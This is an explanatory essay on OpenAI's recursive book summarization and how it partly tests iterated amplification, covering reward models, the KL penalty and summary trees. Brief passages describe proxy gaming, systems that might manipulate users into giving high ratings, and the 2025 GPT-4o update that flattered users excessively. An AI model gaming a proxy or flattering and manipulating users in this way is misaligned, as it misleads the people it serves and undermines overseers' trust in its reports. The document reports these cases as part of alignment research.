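# OpenAI's recursive book summarization as a partial test of iterated amplification

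## Iterated amplification and the tasks people cannot check alone

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too large or difficult for a person to do or judge. A person splits such a task into easier pieces, copies of the system being trained answer the pieces, and the person combines their answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle starts again with a slightly better system. At OpenAI, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described the algorithm in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and tried it on small mathematical puzzles, with a computer program in place of the person.

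Three years after iterated amplification was proposed in 2018, OpenAI applied part of the idea to whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to summarize short passages of a book, then to summarize groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the whole book. Paid labelers wrote and compared summaries at the different levels. Wu and colleagues called their approach "a specific instantiation of iterated amplification", except that a fixed rule divided the book and training began with the smallest pieces.

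### Where a training signal comes from

A machine learning system improves by adjusting itself to a training signal, which measures how good its outputs are. In the game of Go, a program can compute that signal from the final position. People have to supply it for tasks such as driving well or recognizing what a photograph shows, either by performing the task for the system to imitate or by judging the system's attempts. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks well enough to demonstrate them, or take in enough of the relevant information to judge whether an AI system did them well. The system could in principle learn from the results instead, but this would be slow. For example, each data point on the long-term health of transit systems would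 take ten years to collect.

Developers usually use a proxy instead, something easy to measure that tends to go together with what they want. For summaries, Wu and colleagues mention counting how often the words relate to the topic. A proxy can be adequate as a rough guide but fail as a target, because a system that optimizes it hard will find ways to raise the measurement without improving the thing itself, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that maximizes the satisfaction users report instead of long-term benefit to society. Such a system might learn to create a false impression that things are going well, or to manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

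Something close to this happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, made it flatter users excessively. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the model endorsing a user's statement that they felt like both a god and a prophet. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the flattery. Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that over-optimizes a proxy does get better at the proxy, even on new examples, but the proxy is the wrong thing to improve.

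The search for better training signals on such tasks is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of the term. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, while in 2022 Bowman and colleagues used it for the supervision of systems that may surpass people at most of the relevant skills. Summarizing a novel is hard to supervise mainly in the 2016 sense, since a labeler can read the book but needs many hours to do it. According to the same 2026 paper, no leading AI laboratory has yet been documented using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production.

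### Learning from human feedback

For tasks that people can judge, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, now one of several components in the training of language models. They start with a language model already trained on a large body of text. People write examples of good outputs, and the model learns to imitate them, which is called behavioral cloning. People then compare pairs of the model's outputs and choose the better one. These comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which scores each output. The difference between two scores predicts the odds that people would prefer one output to the other. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces new outputs and is trained to get higher scores from the reward model. Because the reward model is a proxy for human judgment, training also penalizes the language model for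 drifting too far from its starting point. Lambert considers over-optimization an unavoidable part of the method.

If labelers cannot tell which of two outputs is better, the reward model learns their mistakes along with their preferences. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are especially worried about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They argue that direct training on human feedback is not enough for these tasks, because human approval does not show that an answer is correct.

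### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues write H for a human expert and X for the model being trained. In the composite system Amplify^H(X), H works with several copies of X to answer a question Q. H asks a subquestion Q₁ whose answer would help, a copy of X returns an answer A₁, and H reads A₁ before deciding what to ask next. After a fixed number k of these exchanges, H gives an answer A to Q. The full transcript is (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).

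X could learn from these answers directly, but it needs a great many of them and people are slow and expensive. So another model, H', learns to imitate H's part in the transcripts. This should take much less data than learning the task, because H' only has to pick subquestions and combine subanswers. Training then consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. Draw a question from a chosen distribution of questions, D, let Amplify^H(X) answer it, and store the transcript.
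2. Train H' on the stored transcripts to predict the subquestions H asked and the final answers H gave.
3. Draw more questions from D, let Amplify^H'(X) answer them with no person involved, and save each question together with its answer.
4. Train X, by ordinary supervised learning, to produce the saved answer when it receives only the question.

In the fourth process, distillation, X learns to immediately give the answers that the slower team reaches after several exchanges. The processes have to run at the same time because X keeps changing. H reacts differently to good subanswers than to nonsense, and H' must keep up as H's reactions change.

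At the start, the model X answers at random and gives the human H no useful help. H answers the questions that are easy enough to handle alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, and X learns those answers too. In each round, H and X together only need to be modestly better than X alone. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say. For example, if every question splits in two, then after ten rounds X stands in for about a thousand people, each of whom took one small step at the bottom of the tree of questions.

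After training, X answers questions on its own, without the tree of subquestions. It may use a quite different method from H's, including shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues thought this flexibility was important because solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves, a slow search calls on the network many times to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict the result of the search. The analogy fails in one respect that is important for safety. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a network that drifts into bad play loses games. Iterated amplification has no external score. The standard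 for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the answers, and if H does this badly, nothing else in the training process corrects it.

Many questions come with more material than H could read, such as a hundred-page design document. H may still be able to split the question without seeing the whole document, and then look up small parts as needed. X, by contrast, takes the whole context as input.

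### A worked example

One of the puzzles in the 2018 experiments is small enough to work by hand. A permutation σ rearranges a set of numbers. Take this one, on the numbers 1 to 8:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Write σᵏ(x) for the number that results from applying σ to x k times over. The task is to find σᵏ(x) for a given k and x; in the experiments the set grew to 64 numbers and k went up to 63. X receives the whole table. H does not, but H can look up single entries, and these look-ups always return the correct value. H also knows how to halve a power:

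σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

Suppose the question is σ¹³(1). Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H asks X for σ⁶(1), and X returns 3. H then asks for σ⁶(3), which H could not have asked before seeing the first answer, and X returns 8. H looks up σ(8) and gets 5, which is the composite's answer. The pair "σ¹³(1), 5" becomes training data for X.

X can answer σ⁶(1) because it learned sixth powers earlier, from a composite that obtained σ³(1) = 2 and then σ³(2) = 3. H can find third powers without X by looking up each step, as in 1 → 4 → 7 → 2.

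Without any learning, the halving rule would save nothing, because computing σ¹³(1) would still take thirteen look-ups, as many as applying σ thirteen times. Distillation reduces the work because once X has learned to give sixth powers in one step, the thirteenth power takes only two questions and a look-up. X learns powers 2 and 3 first, then 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63, so five levels cover the whole range.

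The example also shows where errors come from, since the composite needs two correct subanswers. If X were right 95% of the time on sixth powers, and its mistakes were independent, the composite would get both subanswers right only about 90% of the time. X would then learn the thirteenth power from those imperfect answers. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild version of this. The composite was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, and X was always less accurate than the composite it imitated.

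### What the 2018 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues ran five such tasks. In each, a hand-coded algorithm stood in for H, and H' learned to imitate it.

| Task | What X has to find | How H splits the question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | The result of applying a permutation k times | Ask for half the power, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a chain of up to 64 definitions | Look up its definition, then ask for the variables it contains | 6,000 |
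| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to a point's connected group | Ask for a point on the way to the labeled one, then for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of one-way links | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

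Training began with instances of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to 64, whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. For comparison, the researchers trained models by supervised learning on the true answers. X solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown relative to these models. This met the researchers' goal of matching supervised learning with less information.

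The supervised models needed tens of millions of correct examples, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H. This saved only the expert's labor, since X still trained on an enormous number of questions, with H' and the copies of X supplying the answers. Iterated amplification also used about twice as much computation per question. One run of the composite calls X and H' between three and ten times, and X trains on each resulting question-answer pair about ten times before the pair is discarded, so producing an answer takes roughly as much computation as learning from it.

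These figures show that the training process can be stable even though its target keeps moving and no true answers anchor it. That was not obvious beforehand. They show much less about the price of applying the method to real work, because H' had only to learn a few short, exact rules. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more data, perhaps with a good language model just to imitate H. They listed four simplifications:

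- An algorithm did the splitting, so the results shed no light on whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways in which they would do it.
- The puzzles have computable answers. This made the experiments cheap to run and easy to score, but the method is for tasks where neither a program nor a person can supply the answer.
- X learned by imitating the composite's answers. In many important applications the authors expected to learn a reward function from the composite instead, and to train X against that.
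- The distribution D already covered the subquestions as well as the questions. In a realistic setting the designers would begin with the questions that interest them and would have to work out which others belong in the training set.

OpenAI deliberately left people out of this work. Its 2018 announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, explains that human participants would have introduced complications and that the team planned to bring them in later.

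### Whether people can split the tasks that matter

The OpenAI announcement assumes that people can identify clear, smaller components of a piece of a task, and that they can do very small instances of the task unaided. For example, someone defending a network might consider attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, then how the two could interact. The smallest questions would be ones like whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

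Christiano and colleagues argued that this is a weaker requirement than it seems, because dividing the work only has to help, not be efficient. If ten copies of X under a person's direction do 10% better than one copy, their answers are still worth learning from. Human organizations often outperform individuals even though they have office politics and their members can't simply work one after another, and the copies have neither problem. For the comparison of two transit plans, they sketched a long outline, from construction costs down to interest rates and last-mile fares. The outline makes the idea plausible, but nobody carried out the comparison.

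More recent work gives reasons to doubt that splitting a task always helps. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a case in which handing out subtasks improved performance on factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks captured what a conversation was about but lost the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Bowkis and colleagues add that some subtasks will still require judgments on which experts disagree, and that adding up uncertain subanswers as if they were independent gives an overconfident result when they share hidden assumptions. They leave open whether iterated amplification can work for such tasks. Neither difficulty could have appeared in the 2018 puzzles, where every look-up was exact and the rules for combining answers were known in advance.

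### Recursive reward modeling

In the same year, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind made a closely related proposal in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which was to use trained models to help people judge other models. A person trains a first agent with a reward model in the usual way. That agent then helps the person evaluate the work of a second agent, the second helps with a third, and so on. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing every draft would take the person too long, so an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and follows how the characters develop, and the person judges the novel with this help. The proposal assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it, and Leike and colleagues left open whether small mistakes by one agent grow into larger ones in the next. They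 regarded the proposal as iterated amplification with reward modeling in place of imitation, though Leike pointed out in the discussion below Vika's (2018) *New safety research agenda* that it splits up only the evaluation, not the task itself. Wu and colleagues also considered the book project a form of this proposal, because they saw the lower-level summaries as helping a labeler judge the higher-level ones.

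### The parts of the full proposal

A project can adopt some parts of iterated amplification and leave out others. The complete procedure has five:

1. A person, or a model that imitates the person, chooses the subquestions, and can choose each one in the light of earlier answers.
2. Copies of the current model answer them, so that the person works with the model's help.
3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer or a judgment. Facts and values both enter here, as when someone weighs the cost of a rail line against its usefulness.
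4. Distillation trains one model to give the combined answer directly.
5. The new model takes the old one's place as the helper, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano hoped this procedure would keep a model aligned, meaning roughly that it does what its users intend, however capable it became. In the discussion below Vika's post, he wrote that the final model should be aligned if the process starts from something aligned and both amplification and distillation preserve that alignment. He liked splitting the problem this way because it turns one hard problem into two that look easier, but he expected at least one of the two to contain almost all of the difficulty.

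## How the system divides a book into summaries of summaries

Wu and colleagues used a short program to split each book, rather than having a person choose how to split it. If a piece of text is short enough, the language model summarizes it directly. Otherwise, the program cuts the text into chunks, applies the same procedure to each chunk, joins the resulting summaries in order, and has the model summarize the combined text.

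Wu and colleagues treat this as a special case of a general procedure with two operations: requesting answers to simpler tasks (Decompose) and using any answers received to complete the current task (Respond). In their example, writing a research report on climate change interventions might lead to a request for the most promising interventions, which in turn leads to questions such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. A model could learn both operations. For books, a fixed rule handled Decompose, so the model only had to learn Respond. This made training much simpler, but it meant the system couldn't request extra information that a particular story turned out to need.

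### The procedure step by step

The program takes a text, together with any summaries it already has for parts of that text, and works out what to do next:

1. If the text is below a maximum length, the model summarizes it, and this task is finished.
2. If the text is too long, the program cuts it into chunks of similar length.
3. If some chunks still have no summary, the program takes the first of these as a new task and starts again from step 1 with that chunk alone.
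4. Once every chunk has a summary, the program joins the summaries and the model summarizes them.

A whole novel is too long to summarize at once, so the program cuts it into a few large parts. It divides the first part again, and keeps dividing until it reaches a passage of a page or two. The model summarizes this opening passage and then each of the others in its group. It then summarizes the group before moving on to the passages that follow. The summary of the whole book comes last.

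The general version of the procedure generates one subtask at a time, so that a later subtask can depend on earlier answers, as in the permutation puzzle. In the book version, earlier summaries affect only how the model summarizes the next chunk, not which chunk comes next.

The summarization tasks form a tree. A task's height is the length of the longest path down from it to a leaf. Its depth is the length of the path up to the root, which has depth 0 and produces the final summary. Only the leaf tasks, at height 0, use the book's own text, while the composition tasks above them work from summaries.

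The program tries to cut the book at natural breaks such as blank lines, but cuts may fall elsewhere. Hand-written rules remove material like publishing details from the beginning and end of the book. A random seed shifts the cuts. Wu and colleagues varied the seed to get several summaries of the same book from the same model, and found that moving the cuts changed the summaries significantly.

### The size of an average tree

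Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English prose takes roughly four tokens for every three words. The training books were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words. The program split a book into about 200 leaf tasks of around 600 tokens each, which makes 120,000 tokens, or about 90,000 words. That is close to the stated average, since these figures are approximate.

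Each height-1 task joins 10 to 13 leaf summaries, so 200 leaves should produce 15 to 20 groups. Wu and colleagues report about 20. From height 2 upward, each task joins up to eight summaries, but as few as two when there is not enough text. Twenty height-1 summaries therefore make about three groups, and the root joins the three resulting summaries.

| Height | Depth | What the model summarizes | Tasks in an average book | Limit on the summary |
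|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf) | 3 | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 2 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | 1 | Up to 8 height-1 summaries | About 3 | 384 tokens |
| 3 (root) | 0 | The height-2 summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

Leaf tasks make up about nine tenths of this tree. Each step is meant to shorten the text by a factor of 5 to 10, and the length limits roughly match that. A leaf task goes from 600 tokens to at most 128, and a height-1 task from up to 1,664 tokens to at most 192. The root usually compresses less because it has few summaries to join, but a final summary of 384 tokens is still over 300 times shorter than the book. Wu and colleagues raised the limit for higher-level summaries from 192 to 384 tokens partway through the project, but typical lengths stayed much closer to 192.

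### Previous context

A passage from the middle of a novel is often hard to summarize on its own because it mentions people and events from earlier in the book. The program therefore puts earlier summaries, which Wu and colleagues call the previous context, before the passage. For example, when the model summarizes pages 5 and 6, it receives the last part of the summaries of pages 1 to 4, followed by the text of pages 5 and 6.

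The previous context consists of summaries from tasks of the same depth. The program will probably join them with the new summary at the next level up, so the new one should read as their continuation. In an evenly built tree, tasks of the same depth also have the same height. Their heights can differ when one part of a text is short enough to summarize directly while the part beside it needs another split.

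GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Wu and colleagues trained for this work, can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the earlier summaries, the text to be summarized and the new summary. The program puts the earlier summaries first, then a separator, the text, and the phrase "TL;DR:", which people on the internet use to introduce a short version of a long post. It reserves room for a summary of the maximum length, and if the total is too long, it drops the oldest part of the earlier summaries.

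In a leaf task, the 600 tokens of text and the 128 reserved for the summary leave 1,320 tokens of the context window, enough for ten full-length earlier summaries. Those cover about 6,000 tokens of the book, or a twentieth of an average novel. Higher up, the text to summarize fills most of the window. A height-1 task may have 1,280 to 1,664 tokens of leaf summaries to work from, which leaves room for one to three full-length earlier summaries. A height-2 task with eight full-length inputs has only 128 tokens left, which may be too few for even one earlier summary. More earlier summaries fit when the summaries are shorter than their limits, as they often were.

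When the model reads a passage late in a book, it never has a summary of the whole story so far. Halfway through an average novel, about a hundred leaf summaries come before the passage, and the model receives roughly the last ten. It has also written height-1 summaries of the earlier chapters by then, which would cover several times as much of the story in the same space, but the program leaves them out because they have a different depth.

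Early in the project, Wu and colleagues found that the previous context helped a model trained by behavioral cloning predict the labelers' summaries. Adding the earlier text of the book itself gave worse results. The full text contains more information, but the models' context windows were too short to use it.

### *Romeo and Juliet* as a tree

OpenAI put several of its summary trees online, including one for *Romeo and Juliet*. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a short write-up of that demonstration, gives the number of words at each level. Praxis' *Look Ma, I shrunk Shakespeare!*, an article from an Indian business school, gives the same word counts for the play and the first level of summaries.

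| Level | Number of pieces | Words in total | Average words per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the play | 72 passages | 25,433 | 353 |
| Leaf summaries (height 0) | 72 | 5,809 | 81 |
| Height-1 summaries | 7 | 692 | 99 |
| Final summary (height 2) | 1 | 116 | 116 |

The play is much shorter than the average training book, so its tree has one level fewer. There are only seven height-1 summaries, few enough to combine directly into the root summary. Each height-1 summary covers about ten leaf summaries, close to the usual group size. The first step shortens the text by a factor of 4.4, the second by 8.4 and the third by 6, so the final summary is about 219 times shorter than the play.

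Praxis also quotes a lower-level summary of the balcony scene, which is probably a leaf, given how detailed it is. It follows the dialogue almost line by line. Juliet asks how Romeo got into the garden, Romeo answers that he climbed the walls with the help of love, and Juliet warns that her kinsmen will kill him. At 97 words, this summary of one conversation is nearly as long as the final summary of the whole play, so most of its content has to be dropped from the higher-level summaries.

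The tree illustrates the procedure well, but it is poor evidence of the model's ability because the model could have drawn on what it had already learned about the play. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) notes that the online samples come from public-domain works in GPT-3's original training data.

### Why one model can work at every level

In the climate example, a model would need several different skills, because the parent task is to write a report and its subtasks are to list options or estimate an effect. In the book tree, every task is to summarize a text that follows earlier summaries. The text may come from the novel or from a group of joined summaries, but both are narrative prose, and the input format and instruction are always the same.

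Wu and colleagues first trained separate models for height 0 and height 1, then switched to one model for all heights because they found it worked better. A likely reason is that training at one height also helped at the others. A single tree could still use different versions of the model, because sometimes the best version at height 0 was trained with reinforcement learning, while the best at height 1 was trained only on the labelers' examples.

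The 2018 experiments also used a single model for questions of every size, but that model learned to answer large questions in one step. The book model can summarize a book only after it has summarized all the passages, because the whole book never fits in its context window.

### Tracing a statement back to the book

Because the program keeps every intermediate summary, a person can trace a statement in the final summary to the passage it came from. In an average tree, this means reading about three height-2 summaries to find the one the statement came from, then up to eight height-1 summaries beneath it, then 10 to 13 leaf summaries, and finally one passage. Even if every summary had its maximum length, the reading would total about 5,000 tokens, or 4% of the book.

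The same path helps to locate mistakes. Panofind's *Summary of Documents* quotes a sentence, apparently from OpenAI's demonstration, that wrongly says Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet. A reader can use the tree to check whether the mistake was already in one of the seven height-1 summaries or first appeared in the last step. When Wu and colleagues had a separate model answer questions about books from the summaries, they could often trace an answer to its source in the book, or find where in the tree an error had led to a wrong answer.

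They claim this advantage only for facts that are "relatively isolated". A statement about a theme may draw on dozens of passages, with no single path to follow. Some statements have no source below them. A fact can enter a summary from the previous context, and the reader then has to look in a neighboring branch. It can also come from the model's earlier training. For example, labelers saw the model use the fact that Leia is Anakin Skywalker's daughter in *Star Wars*, though the passage did not mention this.

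Wu and colleagues also write that decomposition makes it easier to trace "what the model is thinking". The tree supports a narrower claim, because it records what went into each summary and what came out, but not why the model kept one event and dropped another. A distilled model that went straight from book to summary would provide less, since it would leave no intermediate summaries to inspect.

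### Books of any length

The other advantage arises because no single task grows with the book. A longer book only adds tasks and, eventually, another level. At the usual group sizes, a tree of height 2 can cover about 48,000 to 62,000 tokens, which is enough for *Romeo and Juliet* but not for most novels. A tree of height 3 can cover up to eight times as much, or roughly 290,000 to 375,000 words. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' report that trees typically reached height 3 and rarely went higher.

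The system can therefore process books longer than the ones it was trained on. A longer book does not increase a labeler's work on a single task either, since even at the root the labeler reads a few summaries instead of the novel. But the final summary is limited to 384 tokens however long the book is. If a book is twice as long, each chapter gets on average half as much space in the final summary, and in a very long book, a chapter's contents may have to go through an additional round of summarization.

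## How human judgments trained the model at each level

Since a fixed program divides the books, the model only has to learn to summarize the text it receives. Wu and colleagues trained it with human feedback, mostly following a method that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had developed at OpenAI for short Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Books complicated this because, while a Reddit post exists before training starts, a composition task has no input until a person or a model has summarized the passages beneath it.

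### One round of training

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The best current model summarizes the passages of a book and works its way up the tree, which supplies the inputs for the composition tasks.
2. The researchers sample one task from the tree.
3. Labelers produce training data for this task. They either write a summary themselves, known as a demonstration, or read two summaries by the model in training and choose the better one.
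4. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 on the data, using behavioral cloning for demonstrations and reinforcement learning against a reward model for comparisons.

The improved model can build the trees for the next round. The project began with demonstrations, then used many rounds of comparisons and reinforcement learning.

Suppose the sampled task is the first height-1 task of a novel, and the model has already summarized the twelve passages beneath it. For a demonstration, a labeler reads the twelve summaries and writes a single summary of them. For a comparison, the model writes two summaries of the same twelve, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. The labeler reads the twelve summaries and both candidates, then picks one. Labelers often compared each pair among three candidates, because reading the input took much of their time and they only had to do it once.

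Labelers earned an hourly wage, and many of them had already worked on the Reddit project. They judged summaries by three main criteria. A summary should cover the important information and leave out minor details, be faithful to its input, and make sense to someone who has not read that input. A fourth criterion for the higher levels was that a summary should describe larger arcs and themes instead of listing events, and labelers decided for themselves how much weight to give it. A summary also had to read as a continuation of the previous context.

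In the Reddit project, differences in length explained about a third of the advantage that Stiennon and colleagues found for human feedback over imitation in their larger model. For books, labelers therefore chose the summary that made better use of its own length, even if one had 100 tokens and the other 200. Wu and colleagues found that, under this rule, length had no significant effect on the quality ratings.

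The model learns whatever standard the labelers apply, so the researchers also checked the labelers' work. A second labeler often gave detailed feedback on a task, and the first could respond. Similar checks in the Reddit project had raised labelers' agreement with the researchers to 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Those comparisons involved short posts that a labeler could read in full.

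### The reward model and the penalty for drifting

The reward model starts as a copy of a model trained by behavioral cloning, with an added output that gives a single number, the score. Stiennon and colleagues train it to minimize this loss:

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ) ]

Here x is the input the model has to summarize, y₁ is the summary the labeler preferred, and y₀ is the one they rejected. The reward model's score for summary y of input x is r(x, y). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two summaries' scores into a probability, and E is the average over all the labelers' comparisons.

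If the reward model scores both summaries equally, it gives each a 50% chance of being the labeler's choice, and the loss is 0.69. Scoring the preferred summary one point higher raises its probability to 73% and lowers the loss to 0.31, while scoring it one point lower raises the loss to 1.31. Training adjusts the scores until their differences predict the labelers' choices as well as possible. The formula uses only these differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. Wu and colleagues set it so that human demonstrations scored zero on average.

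OpenAI's researchers also tried a reward model that directly predicted the labelers' ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. It was about as accurate as the one trained on comparisons.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a summary y and receives the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_BC(y | x) ).

π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes exactly this summary for this input, and π_BC(y | x) is the probability that the model trained by behavioral cloning would write it. If the new model is much more likely to write the summary than the old one was, the logarithm is large and reduces the reward. Averaged over the new model's summaries, this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Wu and colleagues used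 0.02 for most runs, after trying 0.01 and 0.03 earlier in the project, and chose it ad hoc to keep the divergence within a range they considered reasonable.

For example, if each token in a 100-token summary is on average about 1.65 times as probable under the new model as under the old one, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 0.5 per token, or 50 for the whole summary. The penalty is then 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the model gains from the change only if the reward model scores the new summary more than one point higher. A one-point lead corresponds to predicted odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a labeler would prefer the new summary.

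Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the model from settling on a single way of writing and to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. The book project ran into the first problem when the researchers tried to start each round of reinforcement learning from the previous round's model. At some point that model strongly favored summaries that began by saying a character "reflects". From then on, the researchers started every round from the latest model trained by behavioral cloning and also measured the divergence from it.

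Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, updated the model. Most runs lasted 150,000 episodes, each a complete attempt at a task followed by a reward.

### No reward passes between tasks

Each summary was its own episode, and its reward did not depend on what happened elsewhere in the tree. Wu and colleagues chose this setup because the labelers also judged tasks individually.

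This limits what the model can learn about writing for the next level. Suppose a leaf summary leaves out a letter that a character hides in a drawer, so the height-1 summary makes little sense. The height-1 summary may get a low score, but the leaf summary keeps the score it got for its own passage. Training therefore rewards leaf summaries for summarizing a page or two well, and only the labelers' instructions help make them useful at higher levels.

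An episode could instead have covered a larger part of the tree. The model would then practice on inputs more like those it meets when it summarizes a whole book. But the same amount of computation would cover fewer trees, and the reward model would have to judge summaries less like those it was trained on. Wu and colleagues left open which episode length is better.

### From the first leaves to the full tree

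Composition tasks depend on the summaries beneath them, so a model that summarizes passages badly also produces bad training material for the higher levels. A subtler problem is that one version of the model writes the inputs for a composition task, and training then produces another version, which writes summaries differently. When the new version runs the whole procedure, its inputs no longer match those it trained on. This mismatch is worse late in a book and high in the tree. Wu and colleagues did not measure it systematically, but they generally found that more training on leaf tasks led to better-rated summaries at height 1.

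They therefore trained from the bottom up, in three phases:

| Phase | Tasks the labelers worked on | Order of tasks in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| First leaves | The 10 to 13 leaf tasks at the start of a book | One leaf task after another, with each new summary added to the context for later ones |
| First subtree | The same leaf tasks and the height-1 task that joins them | The leaf tasks in order, then the height-1 task with the new leaf summaries as input |
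| Full tree | Any task in the book | Several neighboring tasks at one level, then the task above that joins their summaries |

The first leaves of an average novel cover 6,000 to 7,800 tokens, or about 5 to 6.5% of the book, so for much of the project labelers worked only on the openings of novels. This saved computation because the model did not have to summarize the rest of the book to create these tasks.

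In the full-tree phase, the researchers chose each task for labelers by picking a depth at random, then a random task at that depth. If they had picked from all tasks equally, the root of an average tree would have come up about once in 224 draws. With four equally likely depths, it comes up once in four draws, as often as all 200 leaf tasks combined. In every phase, the researchers trained on all the demonstrations and comparisons collected so far.

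The researchers had no fixed test for when to start the next training phase. They moved on when they thought the lower-level summaries were good enough, partly to avoid wasting labelers' time on incoherent inputs. By the end of the first-subtree phase, the model could already summarize whole books, and the full-tree phase brought no further improvement. A better curriculum might have changed that, and Wu and colleagues list this possibility among their open questions.

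The researchers also reported two mistakes from the early phases. Labelers usually did all the first leaves of a book in one sitting, which saved time but meant they had seen more of the text than the model had. The leaf tasks were also too large. The reward model did not work as well on them as it had on Reddit posts, and the researchers thought they might have learned much sooner whether the method was working if they had used shorter passages.

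### Reading summaries instead of chapters

In the amplification step, a person works with the model's help. In the book project, that help was the lower-level summaries, which labelers were given to read. A labeler with a height-1 task read 10 to 13 leaf summaries, at most about 1,250 words in total, instead of roughly 4,500 to 5,900 words of the novel. At the root, the labeler read about three summaries instead of the whole novel.

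Labelers received summaries that were prepared in advance, and everyone on the same task received the same ones. They did not ask the model anything, unlike the stand-in for the person in the 2018 puzzles. For leaf tasks, labelers read the book's own text, and the model helped only by supplying earlier summaries as context. About nine tenths of the tasks in an average tree are leaf tasks, so the full amplification step took place only in the remaining tenth.

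Having labelers work on single tasks instead of whole books mainly saved time. Labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and over an hour more to summarize it. A demonstration for a single task in the tree, or a set of three comparisons, generally took 10 to 15 minutes. Thirteen hours is 52 to 78 times as long, which fits Wu and colleagues' statement that collecting whole-book summaries directly is over 50 times more expensive per data point.

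A whole-book summary is an example of the final product, while a demonstration for one task covers only a small piece of the work. If labelers had written every summary in an average tree by hand, at 6.5 minutes for each leaf task and 10 to 15 minutes for the others, one book would have taken them about 27 hours, twice as long as reading the book and summarizing it directly. Decomposition saves human time only because the model completes most of the tasks and labelers work on a small sample of them.

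Wu and colleagues estimate that the time spent on about 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons would have been enough to write whole-book summaries of at most 2,000 books. The true number would probably be lower, since comparisons took about a third as long as demonstrations. They also considered less time-consuming ways to get whole-book summaries, but online study guides cover only a few hundred well-known books, and labelers found it hard to write several distinct summaries of a book they had read. The researchers thought that training on whole books would probably have been infeasible with simple methods, partly because the model would have had to work out which parts of a very long text each statement in a summary came from. They did not try it, so their estimate compares labeling time but not the quality of the resulting summaries.

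### How much human data a longer book needs

Paul Christiano, who managed the team with Jan Leike, thought the main point for alignment was that the amount of human data needed does not grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grows only logarithmically. This is a stronger claim than the 50-fold saving, which applies to books of ordinary length.

When people label summaries of whole books, the time each label takes grows in proportion to the book's length. If a novel takes 12 hours to read, a book eight times as long takes 96. When the work is split into a tree of smaller tasks, a longer book adds more tasks without making each one longer. A model that has learned from a few thousand passages how to summarize does not need a new demonstration for every additional passage.

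The logarithm comes from the number of levels. Each task above height 1 joins up to eight summaries, so a text eight times as long needs about one more level. If every level requires its own batch of labels, going from four levels to five adds a quarter to the human work for a text eight times as long. If skill at the lower levels carries over to the higher ones, even that extra batch is unnecessary. The results from models trained only on the first subtree support this more optimistic version, because those models could produce summaries at heights 2 and 3 after training at heights 0 and 1.

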